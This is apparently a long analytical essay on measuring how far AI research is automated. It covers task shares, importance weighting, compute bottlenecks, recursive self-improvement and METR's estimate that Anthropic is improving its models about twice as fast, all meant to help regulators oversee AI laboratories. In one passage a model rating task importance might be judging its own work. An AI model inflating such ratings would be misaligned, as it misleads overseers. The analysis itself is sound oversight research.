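where h is the fraction of today's human tasks that people keep. If people keep them all, because AI only improves at what machines already do, the speed-up is 2.25. If AI takes a quarter of the human tasks, it is 4. If AI takes 90% of them, it is 225. The square appears because taking over a task frees money as well, and the team spends it on the tasks that people still do. A tenfold speed-up is impossible until AI has taken about half of the human tasks. At 60%, AI has to become about 100 times as productive to reach it, and at 80% only about 10 times.

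Jones's argument supports measuring task shares, since he concludes that automating many tasks matters more than excelling at a few. But the result depends heavily on θ. The best evidence for θ = −1 is his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They estimated θ below zero in every field, with a median of about −1. However, they compared teams of different people, so it is hard to know whether the same value holds when an agent replaces a colleague.

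Jones points out that a computer does in a minute a matrix calculation that would take him his whole life by hand, yet economists don't understand the economy a million times faster. He expects a similarly limited speedup from AI in fields that need many physical experiments, such as drug development, but thinks superintelligent AI could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because nearly all the work there is thinking. AI research falls somewhere in between, because its experiments are software but need a lot of chips.

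### Computing power as a bottleneck

Laboratory A's table counts only people's hours, not the time its chips take. A four-day training run still takes four days when an agent starts it. A laboratory where AI does every task on the list (a task share of 100%) could therefore still be waiting for its machines.

Tom Davidson discusses this problem in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought published as a rough note. A software intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing acceleration driven by better algorithms, without additional hardware. Davidson quotes Epoch AI's objection that if computing and ideas each need the other, a software-driven acceleration "could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute". How long that would take depends on the elasticity of substitution between them, and Epoch knew of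 no good estimate. Davidson shows that at an elasticity of 0.83 (ρ = −0.2 in his notation), an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress at most about 30 times faster.

That limit depends heavily on the weights. It is 32 if chips and researchers count equally, but only 2.6 if chips are weighted by their share of costs in the invented laboratory, which is $828,000 of every $1 million. Any limit that starts from today's mix of people and chips also has an odd consequence. If a company had all the chips of a frontier developer and a single, rather slow employee, the formula with equal weights would limit it to about 30 times that employee's output, however many people it hired. Real companies with thousands of staff probably produce far more than that. A limit of 30 times today's output would be right only if today's companies happen to have a balanced mix, and they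 have been adding chips faster than people.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period. If companies responded by buying far more computing per employee, they must have been able to use it in place of people. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that a 1% fall in the relative price of computing went with about 2.6% more computing per employee. On this estimate, AI researchers could largely make up for a lack of chips.

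Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, because frontier models keep growing and testing an idea near full size takes more computing each year. The elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same data gave opposite answers because chips got cheaper while frontier experiments got more expensive. They consider a software-only explosion plausible if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, an explosion requires each discovery to make the next one so much easier that human researchers would produce an explosion without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

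Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing in every company, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The assumption looks doubtful, since *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an Epoch estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the salaries come from job adverts.

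The disagreement depends on whether better researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for this. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the result at full size, a company can run a thousand small tests for the price of one full-size test. If that factor stays constant, the bottleneck remains, because each test still gets more expensive as models grow. But if AI kept getting better at extrapolating from small tests, the factor would grow and the bottleneck would ease.

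In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson's team at the University of Chicago found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also need the most computing to find and validate. But the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, first proved itself in runs about ten million times smaller than the largest of 2025. Finding it took little computing, even if its full value appeared later. We can't tell from a record of successful ideas how often a small test would have shown that an idea was worth scaling up, because the record leaves out ideas that looked good in small tests but failed at larger scale.

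Forecasters who accept the same uncertainties still reach very different conclusions. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, thought it about 60% likely that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten. They assume fully automated research, with no human remainder, and their percentages are judgements. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, former Epoch researchers, don't find an intelligence explosion plausible at all, according to the description of the podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, although they expect explosive economic growth. Erdil's best quantitative evidence, on a related question, comes from a study of computer chess with Besiroglu and Anson Ho. They estimated that each doubling of research effort produced only 0.83 doublings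 of software efficiency, as Tadepalli reports. When that figure is below 1, progress slows down even if AI replaces every researcher. But chess engines are a small field, and the range around the estimate goes up to 1.12.

Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* also predicts that AI will do coding tasks much better than people while the software systems around those tasks keep largely the same limits. This forecast is based on experience in the field rather than measurement.

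Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, argue that the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues say the ideal experiment would give research teams random amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. Because that would be expensive, they suggest asking managers in a survey how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

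A survey like this could show whether extra researchers are useless without extra chips, but probably little more. If researchers and computing count equally, doubling the researchers alone raises output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5, by 41% at 1 and by 47% at 2.58. Few managers could estimate their team's progress precisely enough to tell these cases apart. Yet with unlimited AI labour and fixed chips, output at most doubles at an elasticity of 0.5, while at 2.58 it can grow without limit. This difference is hard to see until AI has multiplied research labour many times over.

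### Progress that feeds on itself

The speed-ups described so far are for an AI that doesn't improve. If faster research produces better AI, the next round of research goes faster still. Cunningham and eight other economists work out when this feedback would sustain itself without more people or chips. Two of them explained in a METR research note that they want to know whether to expect an acceleration because forecasts of AI capabilities inform risk assessments.

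Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link in this loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in the one before, and the strength of the loop is the product of its elasticities. The loop sustains itself if each doubling of algorithmic efficiency increases research effort enough to produce the next doubling.

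According to Cunningham and colleagues, research effort and algorithmic efficiency both seem to have tripled each year, so doubling effort roughly doubles efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds roughly 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For the loop to sustain itself, research effort must therefore double with every 4.5 points gained, or rise by about 15% per point. They estimate that it has risen by about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. They get this figure by spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely too high, and conclude that the loop isn't self-sustaining yet.

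The 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the response is rising. If AI gave no real help during the first 8 points and the whole fourfold gain came during the last 8, the recent figure would be 17%, above the threshold. If the gain over the last 8 was only twofold, the figure would be 9% again. The calculation therefore can't distinguish a laboratory that is far from acceleration from one that has just begun to accelerate. They found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI for their own research, which would help settle the matter.

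Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose a model's compute goes to two necessary processes, and AI can improve only one. Once that one uses almost no compute, further improvements to it no longer matter, just as faster coding stops mattering in Amdahl's law. Some processes also have natural limits. Low-level chip code that already runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum speed can only get twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" in the areas where AI can easily check its results, followed by a stall unless AI also starts to improve the rest.

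Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots in an orchard that take the low-hanging fruit. If the comparison holds, a regulator can infer little from a burst of successful experiments about how research will go once only the hard problems are left.

In Tadepalli's model, the human remainder can keep shrinking. He measures AI progress by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes with 50% success. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. In Laboratory A, one doubling would cut the human remainder from 100 hours a week to about 40, as if AI took over ideation and left only research direction. The automated share of tasks would rise only from 90% to 96%, but the maximum speedup, with all staff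 moved to the remaining tasks and no substitution between tasks, would rise from 10 times to 25 times.

He finds that an explosion requires AI both to take over tasks fast enough and to get cheaper to run fast enough to supply the labour. He expresses each condition as a return on research effort that must exceed 1, and his central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for getting cheaper. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different inputs, though he says this is not the probability of an explosion. Knowing the elasticity between tasks would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Even at an elasticity of 0, his central estimate for taking over tasks would be about 1.35, still above 1, because staff keep moving to the tasks AI has not yet taken over. His main uncertainty is how quickly AI gets cheaper to run.

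This is good evidence that strong bottlenecks between tasks needn't stop an acceleration, as long as the bottleneck tasks keep disappearing. The evidence that they will is weaker. Tadepalli's estimate comes from 96 timed software and research tasks that skilled people have completed, and he assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI. The head of research in Laboratory A might take ten minutes to decide to stop a project, but no one can tell from those ten minutes when AI will be able to make that decision well. Tadepalli also leaves out the chips that experiments need, so the laboratory could still be waiting for its training runs even if the human remainder shrinks as fast as he estimates.

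## Weighting tasks by importance

The 100 hours a week that people still work in Laboratory A can hold back the whole laboratory, but weighting tasks by hours gives them only 10% of the weight. Importance weights would instead reflect how much research depends on each task. The four main ways to get them are to have staff rate the tasks, have experts compare tasks two at a time, calculate weights from a production function, and change who does a task and measure the effect on results.

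### Ratings

O\*NET asks workers in each occupation to rate the importance of their tasks from 1 to 5, and publishes the averages. The survey doesn't define importance, as Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*. According to O\*NET's *Task Statements*, a task is "core" if at least 67% of workers say it is relevant to their job and its average importance is at least 3.0. Every other task is "supplemental".

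In *GPTs are GPTs*, the best-known study of how language models might affect jobs, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) judged whether a language model could halve the time each task takes, then gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. They tried O\*NET's importance scores in one set of analyses and found no significant change. They also acknowledged that ignoring the relative importance of tasks gives some curious results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) also gave core tasks double weight, following earlier studies.

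In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) weight each task by its rating divided by the sum of the ratings for the occupation. Suppose Laboratory A's staff rate ideation and research direction 5 each, coding, analysis and experiment design 4 each, and running experiments 3. The four tasks AI does then have 15 of the 25 points, so the automated share is 60%, compared with 67% if every task counted equally. The difference is only seven points, even though both tasks that people keep got the top rating, because a 5 counts for little more than a 4.

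*Working with AI* (2025) weights each task by 2 to the power of its rating, on the grounds that a five-point scale compresses a very broad range of importance. Each extra point doubles the weight, so Laboratory A's automated share falls to 56/120, or 47%. With a base of 3, it would be 36%. The survey doesn't show which base is right.

The relevance rule raises AI's share instead. Research direction takes 40 hours a week in Laboratory A, the time of one person in a staff of 25. Far fewer than 67% of the staff would call it relevant to their own job, so it would be a supplemental task with half the weight of watching training runs. If the other five tasks are core, AI's share is 4/5.5, or 73%. The rule makes sense for an occupation in which most people do similar work, but in a laboratory it gives a decision less weight because only one person makes it.

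### Paired comparisons

Experts may find it easier to say which of two tasks matters more than to give each a number. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed a procedure that uses such comparisons to estimate how long tasks take, and most of it would also work for importance.

1. For every pair of tasks in an occupation, they asked a language model, GPT-5.2, which one takes longer to do once. They dropped the pairs where it couldn't tell, called the tasks equal or gave an answer with low confidence.
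2. They ranked the tasks by how often each one won its comparisons.
3. They looked for durations that fitted the ranking and, given how often workers do each task, added up to a seven-hour day.

They had first asked the model for the durations directly, but the answers added up to more hours than people work. To check the rankings, they recruited 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations, including software developers. Each worker compared pairs of tasks, saw the resulting ranking and could correct it. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the procedure's rankings matched the workers' combined ranking at 0.50 to 0.66, about as well as a typical individual worker's ranking did (0.46 to 0.67).

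The number of pairs to compare grows much faster than the number of tasks. Laboratory A's six kinds of work make 15 pairs, a list of sixty tasks makes 1,770, and the 542 nodes of Anthropic's index make 146,611. Experts could therefore rank broad categories but not a detailed list. A language model could compare the tasks on a detailed list for a few hundred dollars, but it might then be deciding how important its own work is.

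The third step also has no equivalent for importance. Durations have to add up to a working day, which limits how large each can be, but importance doesn't add up to anything a researcher can observe. Suppose experts agree that research direction matters most in Laboratory A, followed by ideation, experiment design, analysis, coding and running experiments. If research direction has almost all the weight, AI's share is close to zero. If all six tasks are weighted nearly equally, it is close to 67%. Averaging all the weightings that fit the ranking gives 35%, but a regulator would have no reason to choose the average.

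The answers also depend on the question. Most engineers would probably name coding if asked which task the laboratory would be hurt most by losing, since nothing runs without it, but they might not mention it if asked which task the laboratory should do more of, because AI already writes more code than anyone needs.

### Marginal importance

Economists answer the question about doing more of a task with marginal importance, which is the percentage gain in total output from one percent more of that task. The production function used above to estimate speed-ups gives it directly. In the same notation, with w for a task's share of the old hours, q for the amount of it that gets done and r for the inner exponent, (σ − 1)/σ, the logarithm of output is

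$$\ln Y = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln \sum_j w_j\, q_j^{\,r}$$

and differentiating with respect to the logarithm of one task's quantity gives its marginal importance:

$$m_i = \frac{\partial \ln Y}{\partial \ln q_i} = \frac{w_i\, q_i^{\,r}}{\sum_j w_j\, q_j^{\,r}}$$

The marginal importances of all tasks add up to 1, so they can serve as weights without further adjustment.

Suppose AI multiplies its four kinds of work in Laboratory A by 100, while people do as much ideation and research direction as before. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, so each task's hours share is divided by its quantity. The two human tasks contribute 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.1 to the sum, and the four automated tasks contribute 0.9/100 = 0.009. The human tasks therefore have 0.1/0.109, or 92%, of the marginal importance. At an elasticity of 1, r is 0, so every quantity is raised to the power 0 and becomes 1. The weights are then the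 old hours shares, and the human tasks keep 10%.

| Kind of work | Share of hours before automation | Marginal importance, elasticity 0.5 | Marginal importance, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 45% | 4.1% | 45% |
| Running experiments | 20% | 1.8% | 20% |
| Analysis | 15% | 1.4% | 15% |
| Experiment design | 10% | 0.9% | 10% |
| Ideation | 6% | 55.0% | 6% |
| Research direction | 4% | 36.7% | 4% |
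| Automated share | 90% | 8% | 90% |

At an elasticity of 2, where plentiful code can easily make up for scarce ideas, the human tasks would have a share of only 1%. The automated share of the same laboratory is therefore 8%, 90% or 99%, depending on the elasticity, which nobody has measured for AI research.

Jones shows that a research team's spending records can sometimes replace the calculation. In his model, the gain from making machines 1% more productive equals machines' share of spending, which falls as machines improve. At an elasticity of 0.5, if machines became 100 times as productive, their share would drop from 33% to about 5%. This shortcut assumes that the budget is well divided, the same assumption that weakened the case for cost weights.

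Jones also suggests estimating the elasticity with PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark that divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks, which graders can mark separately. Researchers could vary how much of each task gets done, or how well, and see how the final result changes. If a replication fails whenever one part is bad, the elasticity is low. But replicating a published paper doesn't involve choosing a topic, so the estimate would leave out research direction.

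### Replacement tests

In a replacement test, a laboratory chooses a result it can measure, gives one step of the research process to someone else while keeping the rest fixed, and compares the results. The test doesn't rely on raters' opinions or the assumptions of a production function.

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared sources of ideas using an automated executor, which takes an idea in plain English, writes the code, runs the experiment and returns a score. One problem was to improve the post-training of a small model for mathematics, which reached 48.0% accuracy with a standard method. The other was to improve the pre-training of a small language model within a fixed time. They first had each of three models execute 50 of its own ideas. Then they used GPT-5 as the executor for all ideas and changed only the model that supplied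 them.

When GPT-5 executed all the ideas, between 42% and 78% of them produced a valid result. Even the open-weight model Qwen3-235B beat the standard method on both problems with the best of its 50 ideas, reaching 50.2% accuracy on the first. Claude-4.5-Sonnet had reached 60.4% when it ran its own ideas, but the two scores come from different ideas and different executors.

The share of ideas that ran successfully depended heavily on the executor. On the mathematics problem, 84% of Claude-4.5-Sonnet's ideas ran successfully when it executed them itself, compared with 42% when GPT-5 did. On the other problem, the rates were 90% and 78%. A test that compares sources of ideas will therefore underrate a source whose ideas are hard to execute, and its result applies only to the executor used. These are 2025 models, and a stronger executor would probably fail on fewer ideas.

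Si and colleagues also made a less strict comparison between AI and people, in which the models improved their ideas over ten rounds of experiments. The models' best result on the mathematics problem was 69.4%, just above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course that set the same problem. On the pre-training problem, the models cut the time to reach a target from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, while the best human entry on a public leaderboard took under 2.1 minutes. A regulator who used these results to weight human ideation would give it almost no weight on the first problem and a great deal on the second. But the students and the leaderboard entrants also wrote their own code, so the results don't measure ideas alone.

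A replacement test measures the gap between how well people and AI do a task, not how important the task is. If AI's ideas are as good as people's, the gap is zero, even though research would stop without ideas. The gap may be more useful than importance to a government that wants to know whether a laboratory still needs its researchers.

Research direction is the hardest task to test. Si and colleagues chose the two problems themselves before any model generated ideas, so their study didn't test whether a model could choose them. Laboratory A could have AI direct half of its teams for a year and people direct the other half, but that would compare only two directors, and luck could easily decide the result.

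### Weights that move

A task's importance depends on the state of the other tasks, so the weights change as automation proceeds. The table uses an elasticity of 0.5 and shows marginal importance recalculated at each stage of Laboratory A's development.

| State of Laboratory A | Automated share by base-date hours | Automated share by marginal importance |
|---|---|---|
| AI does four kinds of work, in the same amounts as people did | 90% | 90% |
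| AI does ten times as much of them | 90% | 47% |
| AI does 100 times as much | 90% | 8% |
| AI also takes over ideation and does 100 times as much | 96% | 19% |
| AI takes over everything | 100% | 100% |

The share in the last column would fall sharply as AI got better at its work, stay low while people still did a single task, and then jump to 100%, so it would give a regulator very poor early warning. Fixing the weights at a base date doesn't help, because every quantity is 1 before automation and the formula then returns the hours that went into it, whatever the elasticity. Moving staff also changes the weights. If everyone in Laboratory A worked on ideation and direction, the automated share in the third row would rise from 8% to 47%.

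A further difficulty is that marginal importance is a good guide to what slows a laboratory down but a poor guide to who controls it. In Laboratory B, people keep only the running of experiments. If AI multiplied the other five kinds of work by 100, running experiments would have 96% of the marginal importance and the automated share would be 4%, although AI chooses the laboratory's goals. If the laboratory lifted its ban on agents in the cluster and they ran 100 times as many experiments, the weight on running experiments would drop to 20%, its share of the old hours. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, expect similar shifts across the economy, with physical obstacles and institutional rules limiting more and more tasks as AI gets better at reasoning.

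### Rare decisions and interested raters

All four methods describe a typical hour, item or percent of a task, but a few decisions may account for most of a laboratory's progress. For example, a head of research might make one decision about direction each week, and one of the year's 52 might produce half of the year's gains. If AI made the other 51, it would make 98% of the decisions, but people would still make the most important one. Nobody can tell in advance which decision that is, and its value may become clear only after the next large training run, long after staff have filled in their ratings.

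In the experiments on ideas, whether training helped depends on whether we count the best result or the average. Si and colleagues trained a model to produce better ideas by rewarding it for successful experiments. On the mathematics problem, its average score rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, with failed ideas counted as zero, but its best idea in each round did not improve, and Si and colleagues care more about the best idea for scientific discovery. On the other problem, the model increasingly proposed two simple changes, which made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 at the end. Si and colleagues add that gains found in small experiments may not carry over to larger ones, so even the best idea's value remains uncertain until someone tries it at scale.

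The people who know the work best also have a stake in the weights. Researchers may overrate the tasks they still do, and a company has the same reasons to skew these ratings as to skew automation levels. On O\*NET's scale, rating the two tasks people do at 5 and the four AI does at 1 would put Laboratory A's automated share at 29%, while the opposite ratings would put it at 91%.

Outside raters have less to gain from the result, but they also know less about the work. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that good labels require people who do the job or know it in depth, and that most of their own raters didn't. Language models from several developers could also do the rating. Tomei and Klein Teeselink had three models score how easily AI could learn each task in O\*NET, using a detailed rubric, and the resulting rankings of occupations were nearly identical. But they also cite a study in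 which three models applied Eloundou and colleagues' rubric and agreed on only 57% to 73% of task labels. Agreement seems to depend heavily on how precisely the rubric defines what is being rated, and "importance" is very imprecise.

### Whether a ranking is enough

One reply to these objections is that a rule doesn't need exact weights. If experts can agree on a rough order of importance, some laboratories will fall clearly on one side of a threshold whatever the weights are.

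This reply works well for the invented laboratories. The ranking, from most to least important, is research direction, ideation, experiment design, analysis, coding and running experiments. In Laboratory A, AI does the bottom four of the six tasks. Their average weight can't exceed the average of all six, so AI's share can't exceed 4/6, or 67%. In Laboratory B, people do only the bottom task, which can't have more than a sixth of the weight, so AI's share is at least 83%. A threshold of 75% would therefore catch B but not A under any weights that follow the ranking. A government worried about control would also want to inspect B before A.

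Rankings of tasks can also be more stable than the weights they are based on. With an elasticity of 0.5, ideation and research direction both have a higher marginal importance than coding once AI does more than about eleven times as much coding as people used to. As that multiple increases from twelve to a thousand, this ranking doesn't change, but the human tasks' combined weight rises from 57% to 99%.

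The reply fails if experts disagree about which tasks belong at the top. If they moved coding from fifth place to first and left the rest in order, Laboratory A's automated share could be anywhere from 33% to 100%, so the ranking would not show whether it had passed the 75% threshold. Such a disagreement is plausible, since the researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 stressed both planning and engineering.

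## Which parts of AI research still depend on people

Researchers disagree about which tasks matter most, but the evidence from 2026 is clearer about which ones AI can't yet do alone. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June, divides the making of a frontier model into engineering (writing the code, setting up the machines and overseeing training) and research (deciding what to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next). Anthropic reports that in both, Claude works well once someone has set a goal but is much weaker at choosing goals. If that is right, a laboratory like A still needs people for at least a small part of the work in all six rows of the table, not just the bottom two.

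### Coding and running experiments

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. It succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding problems, where the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same job would have taken a person two to three days.

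A Claude model judged which sessions succeeded, and it counted a session as successful only if the user made no corrections. Engineers don't correct mistakes they overlook, so the success rate may be too high. Tom's Hardware notes that all these figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

Anthropic expects that once Claude writes code as well as people do, people will stop writing it and only review it. If they can't review as fast as Claude writes, review will hold up everything else. This is a forecast, but Laboratory A would face the same limit. Checking and the other human work cap its output at about 5.6 times the old level, however fast AI gets. Anthropic has responded by having Claude review proposed changes too. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind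 past incidents on the company's website. Good engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is useful, but it is a poor substitute for people because it would have missed the other two thirds.

People at METR disagree about how much research as a whole speeds up when coding gets faster. Thomas Kwa, who works there, applied economic models to Anthropic's eightfold rise in code, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This result assumes that a line of code today is as good and as concise as a line from before 2025. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion, and the mathematics was checked by Claude but not by a second person.

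The most useful ratings for running experiments come from *ZGCM-1*. Its nine core contributors put experimentation and deployment at level 4, where people only set the objectives, and also rated monitoring high. Agents looked after the cluster, prepared data and ran quick diagnostic tests. They worked from a shared store of scripts, workflows and debugging experience, to which people had contributed the context, so people had done part of the work earlier. The model is also small, with about 7 billion parameters. Keeping a frontier run going is harder, and OpenAI's agents still succeed alone far more often at monitoring runs than at launching them.

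### Designing experiments and analysing results

Anthropic gives each new model the same code, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The exercise involves many small experiments, and AI is far better at them than people are. But it leaves out most of what makes an experiment hard to design, because there is one number to improve, the checks are fixed, and every attempt gets a result within moments.

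A harder test is to ask for the experiments that would settle an open question. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) turned each of 152 papers selected for oral presentation at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, into three exercises. In the first, an agent received a general direction and the papers that the human authors had built on, and had to propose an idea. In the second, it received the authors' idea and had to plan the experiments. In the third, it received their findings and had to write the paper. Each exercise started from the human authors' material, so a bad idea in the first couldn't affect the plan in the second.

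The researchers drew up a checklist of the elements in the human version, and a language model gave the agent's version 1 for each element it contained, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none. The scores were 0.36 for experiment plans and 0.65 for papers. The plans often had the right objective (0.52) but not the same set-up (0.31), and the agents tended to fall back on common models and standard metrics.

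These scores measure similarity to what people did rather than quality. Two good research groups with the same reading list would probably plan different experiments, and an unusual plan that was better than the published one would score badly. The main agent also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an old model by late 2026. The researchers chose it because its training data ended before the papers appeared, so it couldn't have remembered the answers. Newer models may well do better, but their scores would be hard to trust because they may have been trained on the papers.

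The overall scores are also weighted averages, and the researchers chose the weights that made the scores agree best with human judges. Nobody can choose the weights for a task share this way, because there is no accepted overall figure to match.

There is less direct evidence on analysis than on any other kind of work except research direction. OpenAI's 58% success rate covers tasks that researchers chose to hand over. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested whole projects by giving agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, another leading conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended much the same way. Two projects are a very small sample, and the authors may have preferred their own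 approach. Still, they know the questions best, and both projects would have looked finished if judged on engineering alone. Anthropic likewise lists knowing which results to trust among the things people still do better.

### Ideas and research direction

The agents in the ICLR study were weakest at ideas. Their best idea for each paper averaged 0.29, and all their ideas averaged 0.15. They recovered the general problem more often than the method. For the best ideas, 42% of the checklist items about the problem got full marks, compared with 12% of those about the method. The agents also often combined pieces of the papers they had read. In a manual check of 20 cases, 17 of the agents' ideas did this and none of the human ideas did. GPT-6 Astra repeated the check on all the agents' ideas and found that 78% combined pieces in this way.

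An Anthropic result seems to contradict this. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress is measured by how much of the gap is closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 in computing, and they proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves.

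Scoring probably explains the difference. Anthropic's agents could tell after each attempt how much of the gap they had closed, so they could try many mediocre ideas. The agents in the ICLR study had to propose a method without trying it, and a human author had already settled which method counted. People at Anthropic had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the winning method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. So the agents were very good at generating ideas when someone had made success measurable. Such problems may make up a large part of AI research, but a laboratory still needs somebody to find them.

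The *ZGCM-1* ratings fit this account, since architecture and learning-algorithm design rated well below experimentation. One architecture decision shows why a score may not settle a design choice. The team compared several ways of letting the model look back over a long text, and chose one that was slightly faster than the method with the lowest error and nearly as accurate. Another team might reasonably have chosen differently.

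Anthropic also tried to test judgement within a research session. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so 64% of the time.

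The main weakness, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that it picked moments where the human choice was known to be poor. The result doesn't cover the moments when researchers chose well, which may be most of them. The judge also knew how the researcher's step had turned out, while nobody had tried the model's. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the rise is probably real but could be small. The decisions were about the next hour of debugging, and a model might be good at those without being any good at deciding what the company should work on next quarter.

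No 2026 experiment tests the setting of research direction itself, and the reports agree that people still do it. Anthropic argues that this may not matter much, because paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. In its view, even if Claude never develops good research taste, staff could spend nearly all their time on the few percent of the work that is direction-setting, each steering far more work than before. If people still had to do 5% of the work, moving everyone to that share would allow a twentyfold speed-up. That depends on engineers being able to set direction as well as the people who do it now, and Anthropic accepts that more computing and data might not be able to produce good judgement.

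### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All of this evidence concerns tasks, but a government would most like to know how much faster the research is going. The best outside answer so far comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens.

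The data included scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, staff surveys, and spending on agents. METR did not test the unreleased models itself. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plots each model's score against time and compares the slope after October 2025 with the slope before. Unreleased models matter a great deal to this comparison, and Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* With public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and that the rate of improvement did not change. The blogger thezvi points out in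 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models make that argument much harder to maintain.

| How METR estimated Anthropic's pace | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, using redacted evidence as well | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

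The main estimate is that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. Most of the other assumptions that METR tried fit the data about equally well. Most of the team, but not all, agreed with the overall judgement.

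METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the extra pace, perhaps 80%. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff reached no consensus.

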